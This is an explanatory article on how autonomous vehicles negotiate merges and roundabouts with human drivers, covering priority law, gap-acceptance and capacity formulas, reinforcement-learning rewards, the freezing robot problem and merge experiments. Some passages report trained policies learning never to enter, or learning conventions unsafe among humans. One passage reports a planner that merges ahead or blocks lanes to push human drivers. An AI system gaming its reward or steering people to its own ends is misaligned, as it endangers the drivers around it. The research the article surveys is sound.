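# How autonomous vehicles negotiate merges and roundabouts with human drivers, and why fixed yielding rules wait too long

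## How drivers settle who goes first, and how a driving policy is trained

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that software steers, brakes and accelerates. For most of a journey, the software keeps the vehicle in its lane and at a distance from others. Merges and roundabouts are harder because two vehicles need the same piece of road within a few seconds of each other, usually with no traffic light to decide who goes first. Human drivers settle this between themselves, largely by how they move. Engineers have typically given autonomous vehicles a fixed yielding rule there, such as "enter only if no car is within 20 metres". A car following such a rule doesn't negotiate with other drivers, and in busy traffic it can wait at the line long after a competent driver would have gone.

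In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) define an interaction as any situation in which at least two road users seem to be adjusting to the possibility that both intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. Unlike a "traffic conflict", the older term in road safety research, an interaction doesn't require a collision course. This definition suits merges, where two good drivers often settle who goes first well before either is in danger.

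### One car waiting, one car circulating

In this example, one car is waiting to enter a small single-lane roundabout. Another is circulating towards it at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and is 24 metres from the point where their paths would meet. If the circulating driver changes nothing, that car will reach the point in three seconds, which leaves the waiting car little time to enter.

The waiting driver can keep the brake on or let the car roll forward a metre. Rolling forward signals that the driver wants to go first, and it carries little risk because the car is not yet in the circle and can still stop. If the circulating driver slows to 6 metres per second, they will arrive in four seconds instead of three, and the waiting driver can infer that they have noticed and are making room. If the circulating driver holds speed or speeds up, the waiting driver can infer that they have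 not noticed or are not making room, and stops again. When the waiting car creeps forward and then stops, the circulating driver can infer that its driver has probably decided to wait.

Implicit negotiation means settling who goes first through the motion of the vehicles, without messages between them. Indicators, hand gestures and headlight flashes are explicit communication. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of driving systems with several vehicles, gives slight deceleration as an example of an implicit signal to yield. The model in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* is based on the assumption that drivers actively communicate their plans to each other, both implicitly and explicitly.

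Drivers settle who goes first mostly through movement, according to Lee and Domeyer's review of a decade of research, *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*. In one study they summarise, drivers on German motorways described lane changes aloud. Of the cues they mentioned, 42% were implicit, such as a car's movement along or across its lane, 45% concerned context, such as the spacing of vehicles, and 13% were explicit. These figures are only a rough guide to roundabouts, since they come from lane changes. But movement doesn't always influence other drivers. In a driving simulator study of overtaking, which Lee and Domeyer also summarise, brief deceleration "nudges" by the other car had no measurable effect on which gaps people accepted or how fast they responded, perhaps because people could not perceive the nudges on the simulator's screens.

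Some researchers model the exchange as a mathematical game. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an early model in which two drivers each choose an acceleration at every time step, with payoffs for safety and progress. Each driver's choice is the best reply to the other's (a Nash equilibrium). Such a game can have two valid solutions, because either car can go first as long as both drivers expect it. If their expectations differ, both go or both wait.

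People choose between the two in regular ways. In the human data behind *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), a study of a simplified merge, a car was more likely to go first the larger its projected headway advantage, which is roughly the lead it would have at the merge point if speeds stayed the same. For the same projected lead, the relatively faster car was less likely to go first.

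### What priority rules settle, and what they leave open

Traffic law sets one of the two solutions in advance. In Britain, drivers reaching a roundabout give priority to traffic from their right unless signs or markings direct otherwise, under rule 185 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*. In Germany, circulating traffic has priority where the roundabout sign stands below a give-way sign, under section 8 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's road traffic regulations, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013). Similarly, drivers joining a British motorway from an on-ramp should give priority to the traffic already on it and match its speed, under rule 259 in the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 273)*.

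Where a lane ends, German law prescribes the zipper merge, in which vehicles from the ending lane move over immediately before the narrowing, each one behind a vehicle from the through lane. In Britain, the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* only recommends merging in turn, and only at very low speed.

Priority is not absolute. The Highway Code states that its rules advise drivers when to give way to others, but never give a driver the right of way. In Germany, drivers with priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires it, and the other driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. The German regulations also come close to requiring implicit communication by law, because a driver who must yield has to make this recognisable in good time by how they drive, in particular by moderate speed.

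German and Austrian law also let a merging driver disturb others to some extent. A German driver may go after making sure that this will neither endanger nor substantially impede the driver with priority. In Austria, the road traffic act says the merging driver must not force the other to brake abruptly or swerve (JUSLINE, *§ 19 StVO 1960*). On a plain reading, making a circulating driver lift off the accelerator for a second breaks neither rule. A policy that forbids entry whenever any car is near is therefore stricter than the law.

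Austrian law also treats stopping a vehicle, for any reason, as giving up priority. The country's supreme court held in OGH (1977) that a driver who visibly stops at a junction must expect others to take it that way. An autonomous vehicle that has priority and stops out of caution therefore gives up that priority in Austria, even if its programmers didn't intend it to.

Drivers sometimes disregard the written rule and sometimes yield when it gives them priority. Lee and Domeyer summarise a German study of the priority-to-the-right rule in which cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the rule, and both groups were more likely to give up priority when they arrived later or were turning right.

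### Entering too soon and waiting too long

The gap is the time between one vehicle and the next passing the point where another vehicle would enter. The critical gap is the shortest gap that a driver will accept or a rule allows, so a driver with a critical gap of four seconds rejects a gap of three. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. Hand-written rules usually set a minimum gap, a minimum time to collision, or a minimum distance used in place of either.

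The length of a gap in traffic depends partly on the driver at the far end of it. In the roundabout above, the gap grew from three seconds to four because the circulating driver slowed down in response to the other car rolling forward. A car that sits still and measures gaps will miss those that other drivers open only when it shows that it wants to enter. Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019), in *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say the typical rule lets the car go only if there is enough time in the worst case, and call the resulting behaviour "excessively cautious". The average wait under a fixed critical gap can be calculated with a formula, and it rises steeply as traffic gets denser.

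A policy can therefore err by entering when it should not or by waiting when it need not. Waiting is unnecessary if a competent driver would have avoided it at no greater risk. Unnecessary waiting is less serious than a crash, but Markkula and colleagues list congestion and human frustration among the results of overly cautious automated driving.

The basic measure of the first error is the crash rate, which is the share of attempts that end in a collision, or the number of collisions per kilometre. Researchers often count at-fault collisions separately. These are collisions caused by the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose decisions they are studying. This is fairer to a car that another driver hits, but it can also make a hesitant car look safer than it is, because a car that brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind may not count as at fault.

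The second error, waiting too long, is measured by delay, which is the time a vehicle loses compared with an unhindered passage. Simulations can also measure the share of episodes that run out of time. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the car gets through, crashes or reaches a time limit. Average delay over the successful attempts alone leaves out the worst waits, so it should be reported with the share of time-outs. A crash rate of zero means little without delay or time-out figures, because a car that never enters the traffic also has no crashes.

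One driving system can make both errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on merging into a roundabout with circulating traffic. The system collided in 8 of 120 runs (6.7%). On a normalised score of the smallest time to collision, 64 of the other 112 runs rated as ultra-conservative, 39 as conservative, 9 as normal and none as assertive. The eight runs with collisions began with 1.22 to 1.43 seconds to collision, less than any other run. Making the system more cautious overall would lengthen the waits in the other runs without obviously helping in those eight.

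Automated vehicles show similar caution at real intersections without traffic lights. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) identified conflicts by the time between the first vehicle leaving the shared point and the second reaching it. The study had to raise its cut-off from five seconds to ten because automated vehicles that merged behind a human driver so often left more than five.

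### Learning to enter by trial and error

A policy is the function that turns what a vehicle observes into its next action. A programmer writes a rule-based policy by hand. The main alternative here is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. After each step, the software receives a number called the reward. The goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the algorithm plays out an episode, adds up the rewards, and makes the actions that led to a high return more probable.

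Suppose the reward for entering a roundabout is +10 for getting in safely, −100 for a collision and −1 for every second spent waiting, with no discounting. If the probability of a collision is p, entering now has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Waiting eight seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe has a reward of 10 − 8 = 2. Entering now therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 8/110, about 7%. Nobody would accept a driver who crashed on one entry in fourteen, so the penalty for a collision has to be far larger. At −10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.08%.

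But with a large penalty, the policy may learn never to move, and so never find out that careful entries work. Early in training it acts almost at random and crashes often. If an episode ends after 60 seconds, standing still loses 60 points. With the larger penalty, trying to enter loses more than that on average if it fails more than about once in 140 tries. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that simple rewards may produce unintended behaviour and complicated ones are hard to tune.

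The example also shows why the training happens in simulation. The policy has to crash to learn to avoid crashing, and it needs many attempts. Rahmani and colleagues describe millions of interactions with the environment, which can't be done on a real road. In simulation, someone has to decide how the other drivers behave, and for negotiation this choice matters more than almost anything else in the simulator.

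The standard simulated driver is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's preferred speed, s the distance to the car ahead and Δv how fast it is closing on that car. The constants are a maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, a minimum distance s₀ and a time headway T. The car speeds up towards v₀ on an open road and brakes when s gets short compared with s\*, the distance it should keep.

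The IDM formula accounts only for the car ahead, so a circulating car will not slow down for a car creeping forward at the entry. It brakes for that car only once it has pulled out in front. A policy trained in this traffic can learn to wait for a big gap, or to pull out abruptly and rely on the other car to brake. It cannot learn that creeping forward gets a response, because in this traffic it never does. Popular traffic simulators add yielding rules, but Bacchiani and colleagues point out that a simulated car following them will wait forever if the vehicle with the right of way is also yielding.

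In log replay, a driving policy is tested among vehicles that repeat recorded human trajectories. This is a reasonable test of ordinary driving because the speeds and gaps are real, but a poor test of negotiation because the other vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle enters a second earlier than the person in the recording did, the car behind drives straight into it, where a human would have braked. If a recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, that car slows down again in the test, even if the ego vehicle has done nothing to prompt it. A policy's results can therefore include crashes that would not have happened with human drivers, and merges that succeeded only because another car repeated its recorded yielding.

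The remaining option is multi-agent training, in which several vehicles in the same simulated traffic learn together. In self-play, the most common form, current or earlier copies of the policy drive all of them. A car that creeps forward can now get a response, because the other car is also trained to avoid a crash without losing time. Developers can add conditioning, extra inputs such as an aggressiveness level, so that one policy drives in many styles and the traffic is less uniform. No human data is necessary, which is how a project like Gigaflow could run to 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

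The copies only have to drive well with each other, which is the weak point of this method. The reward in the example above has no term for priority, so a population of cars that always let the entering vehicle go first could score as well as one that follows the law. A policy from that population would be dangerous among human drivers.

Simulated drivers can also reproduce most of the human pattern and still miss an important part. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* tested two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as drivers in the simplified merge. Both reproduced the human tendency for the car with the larger projected lead to go first. When people drive, the faster car is less likely to go first at the same projected lead, but o3 showed no clear sign of this effect and Gemini showed the reverse. A policy trained among Gemini's drivers would therefore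 learn to treat a fast approach as a sign that the other car will go first, which would be the wrong inference about human drivers at the same projected lead.

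## Why a fixed gap rule waits so long at a busy roundabout

Suppose an autonomous car waits to enter a single-lane roundabout until the next circulating vehicle is at least τ seconds away, where τ is the critical gap. How long it waits depends on τ and on the circulating flow q, the number of vehicles that pass the entry each second. At 720 vehicles an hour, q is 0.2, so a vehicle passes every five seconds on average.

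### The average wait

In 1936, W. F. Adams calculated the average delay of a pedestrian who needs a gap of a given length to cross a road. The result applies equally to a car at the front of a queue. Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, restates it. With q and τ as above, the average wait in seconds is

(e^(qτ) − qτ − 1) / q.

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive randomly and independently. The chance that none arrives in the next τ seconds is then e^(−qτ), however long ago the last one passed. On average, the waiting car rejects e^(qτ) − 1 gaps before it gets one it can use. The rejected gaps are all shorter than τ, and their average length is 1/q − τ/(e^(qτ) − 1). Multiplying their number by their average length gives Adams's formula.

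At 720 vehicles an hour, a car with a critical gap of 4.5 seconds rejects about 1.5 gaps averaging 1.9 seconds and waits 2.8 seconds. With a critical gap of ten seconds, it rejects 6.4 gaps averaging 3.4 seconds and waits 21.9 seconds. The critical gap is slightly more than twice as long, but the wait is about eight times as long because the car rejects more gaps and the rejected gaps are longer.

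Drivers keep about two seconds behind the car in front and tend to travel in bunches, so real traffic is not quite random. Cowan expected Adams's formula to do poorly at high flows for this reason, and derived a version that includes bunches. In that version, the wait depends on bunch sizes as well as flow. For a given flow, the wait can fall as bunches grow, because the gaps between them grow too. But the critical gap is still in an exponent, so a long one still makes the wait much longer.

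### When the queue stops clearing

A car that waits at the front also holds up everyone behind it. The capacity of an entry is the number of vehicles per hour that can enter from a queue that never empties. It depends partly on the follow-up time t_f, the time between two queued cars that enter through the same gap. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, give a capacity formula that Siegloch published in 1973:

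(3600/t_f) × e^(−q(τ − t_f/2)).

With no circulating traffic, a car enters every t_f seconds, or 3600/t_f times an hour. The exponential term is the fraction of that rate that remains when traffic is circulating. The table uses both formulas with a follow-up time, t_f, of 2.6 seconds.

| Critical gap | Average wait at 720 vehicles/h | Average wait at 1,080 vehicles/h | Capacity at 720 vehicles/h | Capacity at 1,080 vehicles/h |
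|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 2.8 s | 5.0 s | 730 cars/h | 530 cars/h |
| 7 s | 8.3 s | 16.9 s | 443 cars/h | 250 cars/h |
| 10 s | 21.9 s | 53.6 s | 243 cars/h | 102 cars/h |

Suppose 400 cars an hour arrive at this entry while 720 an hour circulate. If every arriving car uses a critical gap of ten seconds, only 243 an hour can enter, and the queue grows by 157 cars every hour. A driver who joins the queue after an hour will wait about 39 minutes. Waits keep getting longer for as long as this traffic lasts, so there is no steady average.

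With a critical gap of seven seconds, the entry can barely handle the arriving traffic, and the wait is still long. Adams's formula covers only the car at the front, but Troutbeck and Brilon also give a formula for average delay that includes time spent queuing. With 400 cars an hour arriving, the average delay is about 8 seconds for a critical gap of 4.5 seconds, and more than a minute and a half for a critical gap of seven seconds.

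These figures assume that every car in the queue follows the same rule. A few cautious cars among human drivers reduce capacity less, but by more than their share of the traffic. If one car in ten needs a ten-second gap and the rest need 4.5 seconds, capacity under the same assumptions is a little under 600 cars an hour, about a fifth lower than in a queue without cautious cars.

### What human drivers accept

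The critical gap of 4.5 seconds in the table is close to what American drivers use. The seventh edition of the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, gives the capacity of a single-lane entry as 1,380 × e^(−0.00102v), where v is the circulating flow per hour (quoted in the National Academies' *Reliability and Quality of Service Evaluation Methods for Rural Highways*, 2024). Matching this equation to Siegloch's formula gives a critical gap of about 5.0 seconds and a follow-up time of 2.6 seconds.

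The US Federal Highway Administration's *Accelerating Roundabout Implementation in the United States* (2015) reports similar values from a field study, in which researchers filmed roundabouts and timed the gaps that drivers rejected and accepted. Across 19 single-lane entries, the critical gap averaged 4.7 seconds and the follow-up time 2.6 seconds. The average critical gap at individual entries ranged from 3.3 to 6.5 seconds. The shortest average came from Carmel, Indiana, which has one of the largest concentrations of roundabouts in the country, so practice may shorten the gap that people need.

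Drivers don't keep to one critical gap either. Studies in California and Wisconsin, which FHWA summarises, found that critical gaps tend to be shorter in heavier traffic. Troutbeck and Brilon note that capacity is higher when drivers are inconsistent, rejecting a gap and later accepting a similar or shorter one.

The critical gaps measured for human drivers probably already include some negotiation. If a circulating driver brakes for a car that is pulling out, the camera records the final gap, which is longer than the one the entering driver first saw. If nobody brakes for an autonomous vehicle with a critical gap of 4.7 seconds, it may therefore wait longer than a person with the same measured value.

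### Why engineers choose a long critical gap

An engineer who knows that people accept gaps of 4.7 seconds may still program seven or ten, partly to allow for sensing error and for whatever the other driver might do. For example, suppose the car needs 4.5 seconds to enter and get up to speed, and its sensors show a circulating car moving at 8 metres per second. The true speed could be 1 metre per second higher, the true distance could be 3 metres shorter, and the driver might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, the other car covers 50.6 metres in 4.5 seconds, so its measured distance must be at least 53.6 metres. At the measured speed, that is a gap of 6.7 seconds.

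Each of these allowances is reasonable alone, but together they allow for a driver who speeds up to nearly 50 km/h on a small roundabout while another car pulls out in front. Mobileye's formal safe distances, discussed later, also depend on stated limits to what other drivers may do.

That example also assumes that the other driver will not slow down and lengthen the gap. A driver who has noticed the entering car may well slow down, but this one may be looking elsewhere, and if the car enters expecting a reaction that never comes, it will cause a crash. Leaving out the reaction is the cautious choice for any single entry, but it makes the car wait unnecessarily whenever the other driver would have slowed down.

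The driving system Autoware.Universe left margins of this size in the roundabout test described earlier. In the runs without a collision, 4.5 to 6.1 seconds passed between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other reaching it, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. That margin alone is about as long as the whole gap an average American driver accepts.

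### The freezing robot problem

Research on robots in crowds gives a reason to doubt that better sensors and better prediction would solve all this. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a person could usually get through.

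*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) sets out the argument in full. A typical planner predicts where each person will walk, then looks for a path that avoids everyone. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each position becomes. A few seconds ahead, the areas where people might be cover the whole floor, leaving no safe path. Predicting each person more precisely solves this in a sparse crowd.

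Trautman then supposes that the planner predicts every person's future path perfectly. The robot still has to fit between those paths. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the floor, and the best remaining route gets worse without limit. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder can block the way, even if they would let the robot through. Uncertainty can only make this worse. Predicting each person's path separately therefore cannot prevent freezing, however accurate the predictions are.

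The fault lies in treating the paths as fixed. People in crowds make room for each other, and the positions they will occupy depend partly on what the robot does. A planner could assume that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot chooses, but Trautman rejects this as likely to produce an aggressive and possibly dangerous robot. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

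probability of a set of paths ∝ (how likely each path is on its own) × (a penalty for coming close).

For each pair of agents at each moment, the penalty is a factor of 1 − α × e^(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them. The constant h sets how much space they keep, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in the experiments, sets how strongly they avoid each other. A set of paths is improbable if any two of them nearly collide. A set in which the robot moves slightly left and a pedestrian slightly right can be quite probable, even if neither would have moved without the other. The planner looks for the most probable set, and the robot follows its own path from that set.

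The robot replans about ten times a second, which keeps it from assuming too much. If it predicts that a pedestrian will make room and they don't, new observations soon outweigh that prediction, and the robot goes around the pedestrian.

Trautman tested this at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A robot had to cross six metres of floor at no more than 0.3 metres per second, among people fetching food. He walked behind it, stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. He compared a planner that predicted each person's movement separately with two versions of the joint model, one that assumed a single goal for each person and one that allowed for several, such as the pizza counter and the soda fountain.

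The separate planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, the single-goal joint model in 28% of 89, and the multi-goal joint model in 19% of 108. The single-goal joint model was less than half as likely to be unsafe as the separate planner, even though it predicted individuals less well because it did not allow for several goals. In this dining hall, at least, expecting people to make room improved safety more than predicting each person better.

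He also tested a simple reactive planner, the closest of the planners to a gap rule, which moved in a straight line at the highest speed that seemed safe. It hardly moved in dense crowds, in effect waiting for the room to empty, and completed no runs at average densities above 0.55 people per square metre. The multi-goal joint model was nearly as quick at most densities as people steering the robot by remote control, but it too nearly always failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

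The experiment has weaknesses. Trautman himself decided when to stop the robot, and he thought his presence close behind it had probably influenced the crowd. Many of the separate planner's failures happened because it tried to creep along the walls, which the robot could not do precisely enough. In a room without walls, the difference might have been smaller.

The argument also applies to a roundabout, with some changes. A car at the entry can't go round the traffic, so freezing means waiting. Perfect prediction would give the exact time of the next long gap but would not create one. Trautman's model gives the robot and the pedestrians equal standing, whereas the law gives circulating drivers priority. A joint model for traffic therefore has to assume that the driver with priority will yield less than the one without.

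Freezing is still a problem for robots in 2026. Even planners trained by reinforcement learning often freeze, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026). One method in the survey predicts where a robot is likely to get stuck and adjusts its speed to avoid those zones. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the robot follow a group of pedestrians going its way, and reports less freezing both among replayed pedestrians and among simulated ones that react. These methods depend on having somewhere else to go, which a car at a roundabout entry doesn't have. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) is closer to the roundabout problem because its planner estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is.

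### How much a better rule can recover

A hand-written rule can be less crude than the fixed-distance kind whose failures the Parma experiments measured. To guarantee 4.5 seconds against a car moving at 12 metres per second, a distance rule needs 54 metres of clear road. A car moving at 4 metres per second takes 13.5 seconds to cover that distance, so the rule makes the waiting car reject a gap that almost any driver would take. A rule that divides distance by speed to estimate arrival time avoids this unnecessary wait. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) estimates arrival times this way for the entering car and each circulating car, and uses the difference to measure how urgent it is to yield.

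Predicting which cars are about to leave the roundabout would also help, because a car that takes the exit just before the entry never crosses the waiting car's path. People find this hard to judge too. Wisconsin researchers cited by FHWA noticed that when drivers rejected a long gap, the gap had usually contained an exiting vehicle.

Another fix is to shorten the critical gap as the wait grows. Suppose a car requires a ten-second gap until three vehicles have passed, and a 4.5-second gap after that. At 1,080 vehicles an hour, its average wait falls from 53.6 seconds to about 12. This simple change saves a lot of time, but it is hard to justify. If a 4.5-second gap is safe after the third vehicle, it was normally safe before the first, so the car waited unnecessarily. If it isn't safe, the car takes a greater risk simply because it has been waiting. The best defence is that other drivers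 have had time to notice the waiting car, but the rule applies whether or not they have.

Creeping forward is the only one of these fixes that can change what the other driver does. It also gives the sensors a better view and shortens the distance the car still has to cover. If a circulating driver slows in response, a car using an arrival-time rule will measure a longer gap and may accept it. In the opening roundabout example, however, the gap grew only from three seconds to four. A rule with a critical gap of 4.5 seconds would still reject it, and the other driver would have slowed for nothing.

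In randomly spaced traffic, lowering the critical gap to a human level removes most of the delay. At 1,080 vehicles an hour, reducing the gap from ten seconds to 4.7 cuts the average wait from 53.6 seconds to 5.6. Nearly all of the excess wait therefore comes from margins that better sensing and less pessimistic prediction could reduce without any negotiation.

The remaining delay matters most when the traffic has no usable gaps. If 1,200 vehicles an hour are circulating and arrive at random, a car with a critical gap of 4.7 seconds waits 6.7 seconds on average. If they arrive steadily, three seconds apart, the car waits until the stream ends. It can enter sooner only if a circulating driver arrives 1.7 seconds later than planned, and better prediction of the stream won't make that happen.

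An engineer could also write a rule for this case, such as having the car creep forward and enter if the next driver slows by a certain amount. Trautman's joint model was largely hand-written too, with a formula for mutual avoidance and two constants to set. But the creep-forward rule has no fixed critical gap. It relies on a model of how drivers respond to a car trying to enter, so its safety depends on that model's accuracy.

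## How people respond to another car at a merge: experiments

Recordings of real traffic are hard to use for modeling how drivers respond to each other, because researchers cannot choose where the cars start or how fast they approach. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) controlled both in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*. In their laboratory at Delft University of Technology, two people drove simulated cars toward the same merge point and could communicate only through the movement of their cars.

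### Two drivers and one merge point

Nine pairs of drivers took part. Each person sat at a screen that showed two roads from above, joining at a single point. A partition and noise-cancelling headphones kept the two from seeing or hearing each other. The cars steered themselves, so the drivers had only an accelerator and a brake.

Both cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch them but not control them. The drivers gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, about five seconds before the merge point. The researchers asked the drivers to keep their starting speed but avoid a collision, and told them that neither had the right of way. A collision froze the simulation for 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

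The cars either both started at 10 metres per second, or one started at 10.4 and the other at 9.6. One car's projected lead at the merge point (the projected headway) was 0, 2 or 4 metres. Since the cars were 4.5 metres long, they would collide in every trial unless a driver acted. Each pair drove 11 combinations of speed and headway ten times each, and 28 of the 990 trials across all pairs ended in a collision.

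Starting position and speed largely decided who went first. In five of the ten unequal conditions, the same car went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision, for every pair. In a sixth condition there was one exception, and in the other four the same car went first in a large majority of trials. The two cars went first about equally often only when neither had an advantage.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted a formula to these outcomes. Leaving out a small left–right bias, it is

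log-odds of going first = 1.15h − 3.41v,

where h is a driver's projected headway in metres and v is how much faster that driver is, in metres per second. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of going first divided by the chance of going second. If both cars would reach the merge point together, a car that is 0.8 metres per second faster has only about a 6% chance of going first.

This is the effect of speed that the two language models described earlier failed to reproduce. The effect seems odd, but a faster car must start behind a slower one to arrive at the same moment, and in this experiment it started about four metres behind. In the two conditions where the cars left the tunnel side by side, the faster car usually went first. Drivers therefore seem to decide mainly by which car is ahead now, and by speed when the cars are level. If that holds on the road, an autonomous car that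 brakes early out of caution loses the position that would have let it go first.

The drivers settled most conflicts early. The study measured the time from the start of control until the cars would no longer collide at their current speeds. The fitted average was 1.6 seconds when the driver who went first had no advantage, and 0.6 seconds when that driver had a four-metre projected lead at equal speed. In most trials both drivers acted as soon as they had control, one accelerating and the other braking, so they already agreed on who would go first. Each pair drove 110 trials together, so they may have partly learned from each other how to agree this early.

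These results also make it harder to sort drivers into courteous and rude. Siebinga and colleagues discuss a study of congested highways that called drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed to let it in. In the Delft experiment, the same person could do either, depending on where the cars started. Some planners for dense highway traffic estimate a driver's willingness to yield, and they have to account for position and speed first.

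### A model with two drivers in it

The speed traces showed that drivers held a pedal at one level and changed it only when something prompted a new decision. They appeared to look for a plan that was good enough and keep to it until it stopped working. Many driver models assume instead that people adjust continuously to get the best possible result.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, built a model around this pattern. Each simulated driver plans one constant acceleration for the next six seconds, choosing the value that minimises

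the sum over time of (v − v_d)² + a²,

where v is the planned speed, v_d the preferred speed and a the acceleration. This sum has no term for the other car, which enters through a separate estimate of risk.

To estimate risk, the simulated driver predicts where the other car might be at each moment, based on its speed, its position and its accelerations over the past four seconds. The prediction is a probability distribution that gets wider if those accelerations have varied. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. When this risk rises above the driver's upper threshold, the driver looks for a new acceleration that lowers it. When the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to the preferred speed.

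The fitted upper thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 across the 18 people, and they help explain which driver in a pair adjusts more. In the third pair, the left driver's threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63. The left driver made nearly all the adjustments, reducing the risk before it could reach the right driver's threshold. The thresholds also shift with relative position and speed, to reflect customs such as the following car being responsible for avoiding a collision.

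The model reproduced the human results fairly well. It had 29 collisions in 990 trials, compared with 28 for people, and left an average of 4.8 metres between the cars at the merge point, compared with 4.5. In two of one pair's ten trials in one condition, the simulated drivers misunderstood each other. One accelerated, the other started braking in response, and then the first braked too and had to come to a complete stop. Human pairs also had misunderstandings, but none ended in a standstill.

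This test is weaker than the numbers make it look. The researchers fitted the thresholds to each person's speed one second after the start of control, so they did not fit the final gaps or the order directly. But they tuned several other constants by hand to the same data and compared the model with the same 18 people.

If the model is right, when an autonomous car hesitates by creeping forward, stopping and creeping again, its changing acceleration makes the other driver less certain where it will be. Moving forward steadily would be a clearer signal.

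### Planning around the other driver's response

The Delft model describes two drivers who influence each other. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that plans how to influence the other driver. It solves one optimisation inside another:

- The car chooses its plan u_R to maximise R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*), its own reward.
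- For each plan it considers, it predicts that the person will choose the response u_H\* that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H), the person's reward.

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars. The car plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

For example, suppose the car wants to move into a lane where a person is driving slightly behind it. The car scores 10 points for merging ahead, 6 for merging behind, and −1,000 for a collision. If it pulls in ahead, the person can brake gently and lose 2 points, or hold their speed, collide and lose 500. The inner optimisation predicts that the person will brake, so the outer one chooses to merge ahead. A planner that treated the person as an obstacle moving at a fixed speed would predict a collision and merge behind.

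The person's reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain recorded driving. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, writes the reward as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as distance to the edge of the road. The weights are fitted to make the recorded driving most probable, under the assumption that people are more likely to drive in ways that earn a higher reward.

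Some of the car's behaviour looks like signalling, although no one programmed any signals into it. It merged in front of people to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Sadigh and colleagues concluded from a user study that the car's planner can change people's driving in the intended ways.

The evidence from people was limited, however. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes the evaluation of this planner as a simulator study in which eight participants changed lanes and crossed intersections while attentive or distracted. The researchers who ran the study mostly compared averaged trajectories by eye and systematically analysed only coarse outcomes, such as whether the person yielded.

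### When the prediction is wrong

The planner is designed on the assumption that the person's reward is known. In the example above, suppose the person fails to brake with probability p, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. The influencing plan, merging ahead, is then worth 10(1 − p) − 1,000p. It is the better plan only if this is more than 6, which requires p to be below about 0.4%, or one driver in 250. The planner doesn't make this calculation, because it treats the predicted response as certain.

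Sadigh warns in her dissertation that robots can endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data, and that a driver's attentiveness varies over time. She also describes a method that searches for human actions that stay close to the learned reward but would cause a collision. In a driving example, the search found such actions within the model's estimated margin of error. A model that fits a driver well on average can therefore still fail to predict a response that leads to a collision.

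One remedy is for the car to learn about the driver during the encounter. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car probe the other driver, for instance by inching forward at an intersection, and use the response to update its estimate of the driver's reward function. Probing gave much better estimates of driving style and attention than passive observation did. It resembles the way human drivers creep forward, except that the car chooses the movement partly for the information it will provide.

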